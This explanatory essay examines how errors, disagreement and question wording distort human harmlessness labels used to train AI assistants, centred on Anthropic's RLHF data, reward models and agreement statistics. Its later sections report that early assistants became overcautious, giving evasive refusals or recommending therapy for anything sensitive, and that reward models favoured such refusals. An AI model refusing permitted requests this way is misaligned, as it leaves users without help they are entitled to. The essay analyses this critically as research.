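# Errors and biases in human harmlessness labels, and how question wording shapes them

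## How a harmlessness label is collected and used

A harmlessness label is a person's recorded judgement of which of two responses from an AI system is less harmful, or of how harmful a single response is. Companies that build AI assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them. They also use the labels to test whether a model can judge harm as well as a person can, commonly by counting how often the model's judgements match the labels. Both uses assume that the labels reflect harm, but they may also reflect the labeller's haste or the phrasing of the question.

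Developers need harmlessness labels because nobody can write a formula for harm. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to continue text, and nothing in that stage makes it more likely to produce a kind continuation than a cruel one. One of the main methods for turning it into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then use those predictions to train the assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in some detail how the AI company Anthropic did this for harm. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and harm looked like such a case.

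### The prompt, the responses and the question

Anthropic hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. A worker typed a message to a language model, saw two responses, and picked one. The conversation continued from that response, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with something and chose the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is called red teaming, and chose the *more* harmful response at each turn. The other response was therefore labelled "less harmful" in the data.

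In an invented example, a user says they are going to take an illegal drug at a festival this weekend and asks how to lower the risk. Response A, "I can't answer that," is an evasive refusal, which means it declines without engaging or explaining. Response B advises against taking the drug, then gives general safety information, such as not mixing it with alcohol or other drugs, staying with friends, and going to the medical tent at the first sign of trouble. A labeler is asked which response is less harmful.

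One labeller picks A because it contains nothing that anyone could misuse and doesn't make an illegal act easier. Another picks B because the user has already announced the plan, A leaves them as ignorant as before, and B might keep them out of hospital. Neither has misread anything. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, counted both harm to the user and help for a user with harmful aims as harmfulness. The two usually go together, but in the festival example they favour different responses, and the word "harmful" in the question doesn't indicate which should take priority. The labeller also lacks facts that would matter a good deal, such as whether the user is fifteen or thirty-five and whether a refusal would deter them.

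Anthropic mostly let its workers decide such questions themselves. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "harmless", and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They selected regular workers for their writing quality, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Researchers usually check labels by labeling a small "golden" set themselves and scoring the workers against it. This was difficult with open-ended conversations because each worker judged different material, and those who raised harder topics got lower agreement scores.

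The loose definition also changed partway through the project, when the regular workers received a message with new ideas for red teaming. One idea was to ask the model for vital information and treat factual inaccuracy as harmful. A worker who followed this suggestion would check whether the safety advice in response B was right. Someone working from the basic instructions, which asked them to get the AI to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, might never think to check.

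### Comparing two responses, or rating one

Workers answer the festival question by comparing responses. A developer could instead ask for an absolute rating of a single response. Anthropic also collected absolute ratings in a separate set of red-teaming conversations, where workers finished by rating from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting the model to say something harmful. However, people use rating scales differently, and Bai and colleagues warned that workers may bring personal biases to the grading.

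Suppose a strict labeller would give response A a harmfulness score of 2 and response B a 3, while a lenient one would give A a 0 and B a 1. Both think B is more harmful. But if the strict labeller rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, A gets the higher score, 2 against 1. A comparison avoids this because each labeller judges both responses on their own scale and reports only which is more harmful.

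A comparison doesn't record how harmful either response is. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response in such data is often merely better than the alternative. If both festival responses had recommended a dangerous dose, one of them would still have gone into the dataset as the less harmful one.

Some comparisons also record how strongly the labeller prefers one response. Anthropic's interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers could not record a tie. The researchers then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so among those they kept, a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

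### From choices to a score

The first and largest batch of Anthropic's data held about 42,000 red-team comparisons. To train an assistant on them, a developer needs something that can judge responses no labeller has ever seen, and this is the job of the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model). It is a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for any response to any prompt. The standard way to fit those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

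P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and P is the probability that a labeller prefers A. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, 88% when A scores two points higher, and 12% when A scores two points lower. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

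The formula comes from a simple model of competition in which each response has a hidden positive strength, p, and response A's chance of beating response B is its share of their total strength, pA / (pA + pB). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and dividing through, gives the expression above. Lambert describes the observed choices in this model as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths. This is an assumption about labellers, made before any data are collected.

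Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, and training reduces the average penalty. If a hundred people judge the festival pair and 70 of them call B less harmful, the best-fitting score gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in favour of B. In Anthropic's conversations, only one worker judged each pair, so training pools judgements across similar pairs instead. If labellers tend to favour refusals whenever drugs come up, refusals about drugs will score well.

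In the last step, the assistant writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score higher. No person reads the responses during this step. The second Anthropic paper points out that even ordinary RLHF takes its reward from an AI model, which was trained on human labels in the previous step.

Harmlessness is only part of that reward. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and the reverse also held, so the researchers trained on a mixture of both. They also checked whether the predicted probabilities matched how often workers chose each response. The match was very good for helpfulness, and the model was slightly under-confident for the mixture. This suggests the models were fitted well, but the check only compares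 predictions with the workers' own choices. A reward model can predict those choices perfectly while reproducing every mistake in them.

### Why two labels may differ

If two labellers give opposite answers on the festival pair, the disagreement could have any of three quite different causes, and what a developer should do depends on which one it is.

One of the labellers may have made a slip, such as losing track of which response was which or clicking the wrong button. This is random error, as likely to go in one direction as the other, so collecting more labels reduces its effect. If B really is less harmful and each labeller independently slips one time in five, a single label is right 80% of the time and the majority of five is right 94% of the time.

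Directional error favours one kind of response. Labellers who are skimming might notice the name of a drug in B and mark it as the harmful response without reading the advice. If this leads 60% of labellers to favour the refusal, a majority vote of five labellers will favour it about 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. Question wording that nudges people towards refusals would have the same effect, even on careful readers.

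The remaining possibility is that both labellers read everything, understood the question, and disagree about values. One thinks an assistant should have no part in illegal drug use, while the other thinks keeping people alive comes first. In that case, there may be no correct label that averaging could approximate, and the majority view depends on whom the developer hired.

Directional error can be hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because a labeller who always favours refusals might be lazy or might be principled. A reasonable test is whether they would stand by the choice after a careful second reading, but the dataset seldom records that. The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish them either, since a 70 to 30 split produces the same score gap of 0.85 whether the minority were careless, misled by the question or disagreed on moral grounds. Lambert lists whether to treat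 disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

He also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise (random errors) and low bias (directional errors), while labels from AI models have the reverse. This is a generalisation about all kinds of preference data. The claim that human labels have low bias needs separate evidence for harmlessness, because the question itself can pull people towards one type of response.

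### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement above chance and dividing it by the most that could have been achieved above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

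A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The simplest definition of chance in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, assumes each person tosses a fair coin, so two people choosing between two options would agree 50% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time in 2022. On balanced two-way choices, that gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

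The word "balanced" matters because chance agreement rises when both labellers favour the same kind of response. If each favours the refusal in 80% of pairs, they will agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same 63% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.16, which is worse than chance. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which each labeller picks each kind of response.

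A high kappa also has limits, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement caused by a shared mistake. For example, two labellers who both skim and mark down any response that names a drug will agree almost perfectly.

### Putting the question to a machine

Human labels are slow and expensive. Lambert puts the price of one at a dollar or more in 2026, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. Training on AI labels goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had a language model, instead of a crowdworker, make the harmlessness comparison. The model received the conversation, the two responses and a written principle. One principle was to choose the response that was less harmful and that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers wrote sixteen principles,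 which formed the "constitution", and drew one at random for each comparison. In the basic version, they used the model's probability for each answer as the label. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, kept human labels for helpfulness, and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

Someone still writes the question, and its wording still matters. For the festival pair, the principle about a wise and friendly person probably favours B, since few such people would answer a friend with "I can't answer that," while a principle against assisting illegal acts could favour A.

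Bai and colleagues replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with AI labels, but they still used human judgement to check the results. They tested AI labellers on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written, then had crowdworkers compare the harmlessness of responses from the finished assistants. They wanted to make human supervision more efficient without removing it entirely, and they worried that a smaller need for human feedback would make it easier to deploy systems that nobody had properly observed. They also had little else to check against, since an AI labeller can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about harm, and its own labels will not reveal the error.

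## How often human harmlessness labels are wrong or contradictory

Researchers have to estimate errors in harmlessness labels indirectly, because there is no definitive set of correct labels to check them against. They have measured how often people agree with each other, and they have used AI models to pick out suspicious labels for people to recheck. The results support estimates from about one label in twenty to more than one in three, depending on what counts as an error.

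### What the 63% figure measured

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues calculated this figure after collecting the data and called it poor compared with similar projects. They had never screened workers for agreement, so the low figure isn't very surprising.

The 63% figure covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the 320 comparisons came from a test set that mixed the two. Harmlessness comparisons made up about 44,000 of the 140,000 in the full data. If the sample had the same mix, about 100 of its pairs concerned harm, and agreement on those could have been higher or lower than 63%. The researchers also suspected they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model predicted workers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Even a fair sample of 320 has a usual margin of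 error of about five points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 68%.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, and that a researcher and a crowdworker each get it wrong with probability e, independently of each other. There are only two options, so they agree when both are right or when both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

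Setting this equal to 0.63 gives e of about 0.245, so each side is wrong about a quarter of the time. Across the margin of error, the error rate ranges from 20% (at 68% agreement) to 30% (at 58%).

This calculation treats the researchers as no better than the workers. If the researchers never erred, every disagreement would be a worker's mistake, and the workers would be wrong 37% of the time. In general, if researchers err at rate r and workers at rate w, agreement is (1 − r)(1 − w) + rw, and many combinations give the same 63%:

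| Researchers' error rate | Crowdworkers' error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 17.5% |
| 37% | 0% |

The agreement figure doesn't show which row is right. The researchers deliberately did not define harm, so there was no written standard for judging either side's labels. Most people will still favor the upper rows, because the researchers had thought about the task for longer.

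The calculation fails if researchers and workers tend to err on the same pairs. Suppose something about the question leads both groups to favor the wrong response in 20% of pairs, and that across all pairs each group independently picks the response it doesn't favor 24.5% of the time. Agreement stays at 63%, but each group is now wrong about 35% of the time.

Errors may also cluster on hard pairs. If 26% of pairs were easy enough that nobody got them wrong, and the other 74% were coin tosses, agreement would again be 63%, and each side would be wrong on 37% of pairs.

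Disagreement about values has the opposite effect. If researchers and workers disagreed over values on 37% of pairs, as two careful people might in the festival example, and made no mistakes, they would still agree on only 63%. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 24.5%.

Anthropic's reward model offers some evidence that part of the disagreement comes from random mistakes by crowdworkers. On the same 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that the model agreed with the crowdworkers most often, as expected, since it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. The largest version also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Random mistakes in the crowdworkers' labels could explain this, because training on many labels averages them out.

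However, random errors alone probably don't explain why the model agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the researchers. If all errors were independent, the model would agree most with the more accurate group, so the crowdworkers would have to be more accurate than the researchers. It seems more likely that the crowdworkers shared some habits or values that the researchers did not, and that the model learned those too. The evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only 320 comparisons and one of the differences was described as slight.

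### Agreement when the question is only about harm

Another Anthropic team (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement on harm alone in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 red-team conversations and rated, from 0 to 4, how successfully the attacker had got the assistant to say something bad. Half the conversations were with a model that was only prompted to behave well, and half were with a model trained by RLHF. The attacker had already rated each conversation on the same scale, so each had four ratings.

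The researchers used Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Across all four ratings it was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to two categories, counting a 3 or a 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure. It reached 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

Some of the original disagreement was therefore about how to use the scale. The ordinary form of Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 against a 4, and merging the categories removes many of these near misses. Leaving out the attackers removes people who were rating their own attacks. Even then, agreement among three people who read the same conversation and only had to choose between success and failure was little more than halfway from chance to perfect. Ganguli and colleagues described their results as "poor to fair agreement" on what makes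 an attack successful.

A kappa of 0.55 is still better than 0.26, the kappa for 63% agreement on balanced choices. Attackers reported success in about 35% of conversations across the whole dataset. If the reviewers used the success category at that rate, any two of them would have agreed about 80% of the time. But their task was probably easier than choosing between two responses to the same message, which can be almost equally bad. The attackers' ratings clustered at 0 and 4, which suggests that many conversations were clear cases.

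Labelers can also agree because none of them knows enough to judge the answer. Ganguli and colleagues noted that judging an answer about building a bomb or making methamphetamine takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and they didn't know whether their crowdworkers had it. Three laypeople might all mark a confident but useless recipe as very harmful, or all miss the one detail in a vague answer that would alarm a chemist.

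The labels also came mostly from a small group of people. About 50 of the roughly 300 attackers produced about 80% of the conversations, an average of more than 600 each. If one of these people had an odd idea of what counts as harmful, it could affect many labels. The wisdom of the crowd that Anthropic hoped for depends on individual quirks cancelling out, and they cancel less well when so few people produce most of the labels.

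*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a training method that uses separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other on 66.53% of direct safety comparisons, slightly less than the 69.00% for helpfulness. Agreement was lower still, at 61.65%, when the researchers used the older method of asking for one overall preference on other questions. If workers make errors independently, the 66.53% agreement on safety means that each worker is wrong about 21% of the time.

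The project's researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Inspectors probably approve a label more readily than they would choose the same one unprompted, because they can accept either answer to a close call. This may explain why approval reached 90% when agreement was only 67%. Approval rates may therefore make labels look more reliable than a second, independent set of labels would.

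Close calls could account for much of the disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which annotators compared 209 pairs of responses and could call a tie, though the prompts were general rather than about harm. A group of trained annotators and a group from the general public gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. In nearly all the other disagreements, only one group called a tie. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences, which probably removed many near-ties, but near-ties that labellers marked more strongly stayed in the data and counted as much as clear preferences. People can also contradict themselves, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found by comparing each annotator's scores for similar prompts.

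People can agree well on Anthropic's material when they share a set of definitions. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers identified which human values appeared in the dataset's responses. They studied the data together, agreed on a taxonomy of values and a protocol for resolving discrepancies, and then each coded the same 200 items alone. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85. This shows that the conversations are clear enough for people to code consistently. It doesn't show that harmlessness labels could reach 0.85, because the researchers weren't judging which response was less harmful. The higher agreement may come from the definitions, the training or the easier question.

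Some later projects have used AI to make labels more consistent. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset that a team of more than 28 annotators labelled jointly with AI, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and reports that working with AI greatly improved consistency. But annotators who see or build on a model's judgements may also copy its mistakes. Labels made this way are a weaker check on an AI labeller than labels made without AI.

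### Eight reward models vote on the labels

Finding the wrong labels requires checking individual pairs, because agreement rates don't identify them. Anthropic's dataset has far too many pairs for people to recheck, so *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to choose which ones to check.

They chose eight high-scoring models from RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Each of the eight scored both responses in every pair in Anthropic's data. If the response that the crowdworker had favoured got the higher score, the human label won that model's vote. A label could therefore win anything from no votes to eight. For the harmlessness part of the data, the results were as follows, with the third row worked out by subtraction:

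| Votes for the human label | Share of harmlessness labels |
|---|---|
| None | 8.02% |
| One to three | 30.94% |
| Four to seven | 38.75% |
| All eight | 22.29% |

In about 39% of pairs (the first two rows combined), most of the models disagreed with the human label. This is close to the 37% error rate that crowdworkers would have if Anthropic's researchers were always right. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 63% agreement rate behind the 37% figure comes from a small sample of mostly helpfulness comparisons. More importantly, a vote against a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

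One reason is that the models had learned from preference data, and five of the eight had Anthropic's own dataset in their listed training data. A model trained on a label will tend to reproduce it, so support from all eight models is weaker evidence that a label is right, and support from none is stronger evidence that it is wrong. But models mostly learn the usual pattern of choices from such data, so they may reject a careful worker's unusual view of harm as well as a misclick.

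The eight votes also aren't independent. Three of the reward models started from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and another four from versions of Mistral 7B, and their training sets overlapped heavily. They scored between 81% and 92% on RewardBench's safety pairs. If eight models each had a 12% chance of error and their errors were independent, all eight would be wrong together about once in 23 million pairs. Because these models share so much of their origins and training data, that must happen far more often.

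The reward models also arguably used a different criterion from Anthropic's workers, who had picked the more harmful response. The models scored general quality, which includes helpfulness and so can conflict with harmlessness. In the festival example, a model that rewards useful detail would vote for the safety advice. If the worker had marked "I can't answer that" as less harmful, the label would lose the vote even though the worker had answered the question as asked.

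Evidence from factual consistency labels suggests that model disagreement can overstate human error. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to recheck labels of whether a text is factually consistent with its source. In one summarisation dataset, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the original labels. After experts reviewed the disputed cases, the error rate was 16.9%, less than half the disagreement rate. Experts can settle most disputes about factual consistency by reading the source, but disputes about harm are often harder to settle.

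### What people found when they relabelled 160 pairs

Besides using the votes, Yeh and colleagues had their own annotators judge 160 pairs, 40 from each of the four vote groups. The annotators could prefer either response, as Anthropic's workers had, but they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

When no model had voted for the human label, these annotators often sided with the models and preferred the response that the worker had rejected. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases where they did so to clear mistakes by the original labeller. Even if the annotators had opposed all of the 8.02% of harmlessness labels that won no votes, this rate would mean that roughly 5% of harmlessness labels are mistakes that everyone can spot. The estimate rests on at most 40 pairs, drawn from both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and it misses any mistake that at least one of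 the models would also have made.

A label that looks clearly wrong may be defensible. In one example from Yeh and colleagues, a user who has been asking how to tie somebody up asks whether kicking him in the face would make him fight less. The preferred response rambles about aliens and building a spaceship. The other says that it probably wouldn't, and that it would be more likely to provoke him. Yeh and colleagues count the label as a mistake because the second response is concise and discourages violence, while the first is a hallucination. They are surely right if the question is which response is better. But a worker looking for the more harmful one might have reasoned that nonsense about aliens can't help anyone hurt a captive, while tactical advice about how he will react possibly could.

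Clear mistakes are only one of the six sources of unreliability that Yeh and colleagues identified. Some questions are highly subjective or lack context, such as a request for things to do in San Diego from a user whose tastes the annotators don't know. Annotators also sometimes apply different criteria, disagreeing about whether helpfulness matters more than harmlessness or whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question. Even when they agree on the criteria, they may have different thresholds, so that two people notice the same flaw but only one thinks it serious enough to determine the label. None of these is an error in the usual sense, and a more careful annotator would not necessarily choose a different label.

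The remaining two sources concern the responses. Both responses may contain harmful suggestions, such as workable ways to kill birds or cheat in an exam, or both may be false or irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues argue that labellers then have no justifiable basis for calling one response less harmful, so if they must choose, they will choose at random or rely on a trivial detail. That seems slightly too strong, because two harmful answers can differ a good deal in how much harm they would do. A person could sensibly prefer the vaguer instructions for cheating. But when the difference is trivial, asking more people to choose will only produce more arbitrary choices.

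For the pairs their annotators agreed on least, Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the unreliability to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjectivity, so plain mistakes could explain only a small share. For the pairs where annotators agreed that both responses were bad, they attributed 39% of cases to harmful suggestions in both responses, 36% to misinformation or irrelevance in both, and 25% to different criteria.

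These percentages aren't rates for the whole dataset, because the researchers took the same number of pairs from each vote group. Labels with no votes made up a quarter of the sample but only 8% of the harmlessness data. The results are more useful for interpreting the vote table. In the harmlessness data, pairs with two bad responses were most common where the human label had won one to three votes. That group holds nearly 31% of harmlessness labels, which shouldn't all be treated as wrong, since many of the pairs may have no good answer. For this reason, when Yeh and colleagues built a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, they removed the harmlessness pairs in this group but reversed the labels that had won no votes.

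In the same work, a model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the labels in Anthropic's test set, which again mixes helpfulness and harmlessness. A model can't predict random slips, because nothing in a conversation shows when a worker will click the wrong button. If 35% were random slips, even a perfect model would match only 65% of the labels. The 72% accuracy therefore means that random slips affect at most 28% of the labels, give or take sampling error. This limit doesn't apply to directional errors, because a model can learn to predict them.

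### Checks on individual responses

The labels discussed so far compare responses. Other datasets label each response or conversation as safe or unsafe, and there the direction of an error matters a great deal. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines several datasets used to train harmless models, including Anthropic's. It gives the example of unsafe conversations that annotators marked as safe, which could teach a model to produce harmful responses. Marking safe conversations as unsafe would teach a model to avoid harmless things.

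Checking such labels with another model has the same problem as the reward-model vote, since disagreement may only mean that the model has a different threshold for harm. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) tests language models as checkers of subjective labels. Its datasets include posts that people had labelled for whether they harm the LGBTQ group they mention, which can depend on whether the writer is using a slur as an insult or reclaiming it. One prompt partly avoids the threshold problem by having the model judge whether the existing label makes sense "under some reasonable interpretation", rather than give its own label. Either choice in the festival example would pass this check, but a label that called a dangerous dose safe would fail. This comes closer to separating mistakes from differences in values, although a model that tends to accept whatever label it is shown will let too many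 bad ones through.

How often a harmlessness label is judged wrong can depend a lot on who rechecks it. In a small check from June 2026, reported in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people each reviewed 76 responses that an automated judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They overturned one, none and three of the safe verdicts, respectively, and seven, five and fifteen of the unsafe ones. The paper concludes that the judge is stricter than people are. However, the annotator who overturned fifteen unsafe verdicts and the one who overturned five must have disagreed with each other on at least ten of the same 76 responses. The judge's error rate on the responses it had called unsafe was about 20% measured against the first annotator and about 7% against the second.

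## Asking for the more harmful response: what happened in Anthropic's data

Anthropic needed to know which responses were less harmful, but it asked its red-teaming crowdworkers to choose the more harmful one. In their paper on RLHF, Bai and colleagues explained this choice and said they regretted it. They believed the choice had made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to ask for the less harmful response instead.

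Asking workers to choose the more harmful response made sense for finding faults. Workers were trying to make the model behave badly, and the researchers wanted them to be able to exploit it fully, since Anthropic was also studying harmful behaviour for its own sake. Ganguli and colleagues, who carried out that study, add that a language model's responses vary between attempts, so showing two at a time gave an attacker twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. They also note that each choice produced a labelled pair for training a reward model.

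### One pair and a whole conversation

For a single pair, asking which response is more harmful seems equivalent to asking which is less harmful, because Anthropic could reverse the label and train its reward models to predict the less harmful response. This assumes that people who pick one response as more harmful would pick the other as less harmful, which only an experiment on wording could confirm.

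In Anthropic's interface, however, the choice also decided which response the conversation would continue from. Suppose a worker plays a user whose neighbour keeps blocking the drive, and asks how to damage the neighbour's car. One response declines, asks what has been happening, and suggests complaining to the council. The other says that scratching the paint would be satisfying. The worker picks the second response as more harmful. This label is useful for training the reward model, because the response marked as less harmful is a good one.

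The conversation now continues as though the assistant had agreed to help. The user asks what would cost the neighbour most, and both new responses comply, one vaguely and the other in detail. The worker picks the detailed one, so the vague one is recorded as less harmful. On the third turn, the user asks how to avoid suspicion. One response suggests an alibi and the other says "I can't answer that." The worker picks the alibi, so the evasive refusal is recorded as less harmful.

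All three labels are correct, but only the first pair contained a good answer. The refusal on the third turn was less harmful than the alibi it was paired with, but nobody compared it with a reply that tried to calm the user down. If the worker had continued from the less harmful response each time, the second turn would have followed the suggestion about the council. The user could still have pushed for revenge, but the assistant's next two responses would more likely have been decent, and the worker could have compared a fair answer with a better one.

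The effect builds up quickly. Suppose each response has a 50% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. In a given turn, a worker who continues from the more harmful of two responses avoids a harmful reply only if both are harmless, which happens 25% of the time, compared with 75% for a worker who continues from the less harmful one. By the third turn, 6% of conversations that followed the more harmful response are still free of harmful replies, compared with 56% of those that followed the less harmful one.

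The chance of a harmful response changes from turn to turn. A model that has complied with one request may comply with the next, although Ganguli and colleagues show examples of assistants that answered at first and then backed away as the requests got worse. A typical conversation had about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of the pairs came after at least one choice that favoured harm.

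### Why evasive refusals scored well

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that the assistants had been trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Anthropic's researchers supported this by comparing the reward model's scores for the assistant's responses with its scores for the responses in the data. The assistant's responses scored within the usual range on ordinary requests for help, but near the very top of the range on red-team prompts. Few examples in the data had scores that high.

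Bai and colleagues saw that the obvious remedy, collecting more examples of very good responses, wouldn't help if a flat refusal already counted as the least harmful response. They thought "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model only has to learn which requests are harmful to use it. A refusal is also hard to improve on when the only question is which response does less harm.

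Anthropic's researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". The data showed the model what to avoid, but workers had kept steering the conversation towards the worse response, so beyond the first turn the model never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

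One of the paper's samples shows the difference. The researchers gave their assistant a prompt that Google had used with its own dialogue model, LaMDA, in which a user asks how to poison a girlfriend. LaMDA's response was an instruction not to poison her and a question about what the problem was. The response from Anthropic's assistant was an apology and a statement that an automated assistant could not provide that information. Neither response would help the user poison someone, but LaMDA's question at least gives the user a reason to keep talking.

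Later rounds of data collection didn't fill the gap. Anthropic used a fairly basic assistant for its first batch of comparisons and better ones for later batches. The later batches added about 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only about 2,000 for harmlessness. So about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons came from the most basic assistant, which was presumably the least able to produce a good answer to a harmful request.

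The helpfulness data may have supplied a few good examples. Its detailed instructions told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and a later message encouraged them to ask for help with tasks that merely seemed bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of swearing to make it friendly. Bai and colleagues also made the assistant less evasive overall by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training, but this couldn't supply the missing comparisons between a refusal and a better response.

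### What the "less harmful" responses looked like

An outside audit supports the claim that good answers were scarce. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 10% of the responses that Anthropic's workers had in effect labelled less harmful, about 4,200 in all. They didn't challenge the workers' ideas of what counts as harm, and sorted the responses by how the assistant had dealt with the request:

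| Type of response labelled less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repeats the question, or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

A developer would want an assistant to copy fewer than one in eight of these responses. The other figures aren't error rates, because a worker who chose correctly between two harmful responses still left a harmful one in the data. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice".

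The audit can't show how much of this was due to the instruction. A weak assistant would have given few good answers to people trying to provoke it, however the instruction was worded. Sorting the same responses by turn would help, since the first turn came before any steering. If acceptable answers were much more common on the first turn than on later ones, steering would be a likely cause.

Refusals can't have been common among the responses labelled less harmful, because the audit found that safety refusals and helpful explanations together made up only 11.8% of them. Nonsense and misunderstandings were far more common. Like evasive refusals, these give the user nothing to misuse, so a reward model could still have learned from them that it is safest not to engage.

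At least one open-source reward model scored the ability to refuse more highly after training on this data than an earlier version did without it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, found this by having GPT-4 Turbo label features of the conversations across Anthropic's whole dataset, then estimating how much each feature added to the model's scores. Because the dataset also includes the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness labels may not be the only cause.

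More direct evidence comes from one of the assistants that Ganguli and colleagues tested. A language model wrote sixteen responses to each message, a reward model ranked them, and the worker saw the top two. This assistant was the hardest to provoke into harmful responses, and the researchers' impression was that it tended to avoid them by being evasive. It was not trained further on the reward model's scores, so the ranking itself must have favoured evasive responses. How strongly it did so is unclear, because the researchers did not count the evasive responses.

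### The fault in the opposite question

In early versions of the experiment, Anthropic asked workers to pick the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues report in a footnote that workers sometimes found it confusing to do this while also trying to produce harmful behaviour, and that this often led to errors in the data.

The footnote gives no error rate, but the errors probably favoured harmful responses. A worker who finally gets the model to say something vile after several minutes of trying will be tempted to click on that response. Under the "least harmful" question, that click records the vile response as the better one. The opposite mistake seems less likely, because the worker has no similar reason to click on the less harmful response.

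Under the "more harmful" question, the worker can choose the response that the attack was meant to produce. That should make each label more accurate, but it also makes the conversation more harmful, which leads to a poorer selection of response pairs. Anthropic therefore had to choose between more accurate labels and a better selection of pairs.

A developer could avoid much of this by letting the attacker choose which response to continue from and having somebody who isn't attacking the model label the pair, instead of using one click for both. That would fix the confusion, but the attacker would still steer the conversation by choosing responses. The interface could prevent this by continuing from a randomly chosen response. However, the person labeling has to be paid, and an attacker who can't keep following a line of attack will find fewer faults. Bai and colleagues planned to write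 clearer instructions and have workers choose the best response available.

### Two explanations for evasiveness

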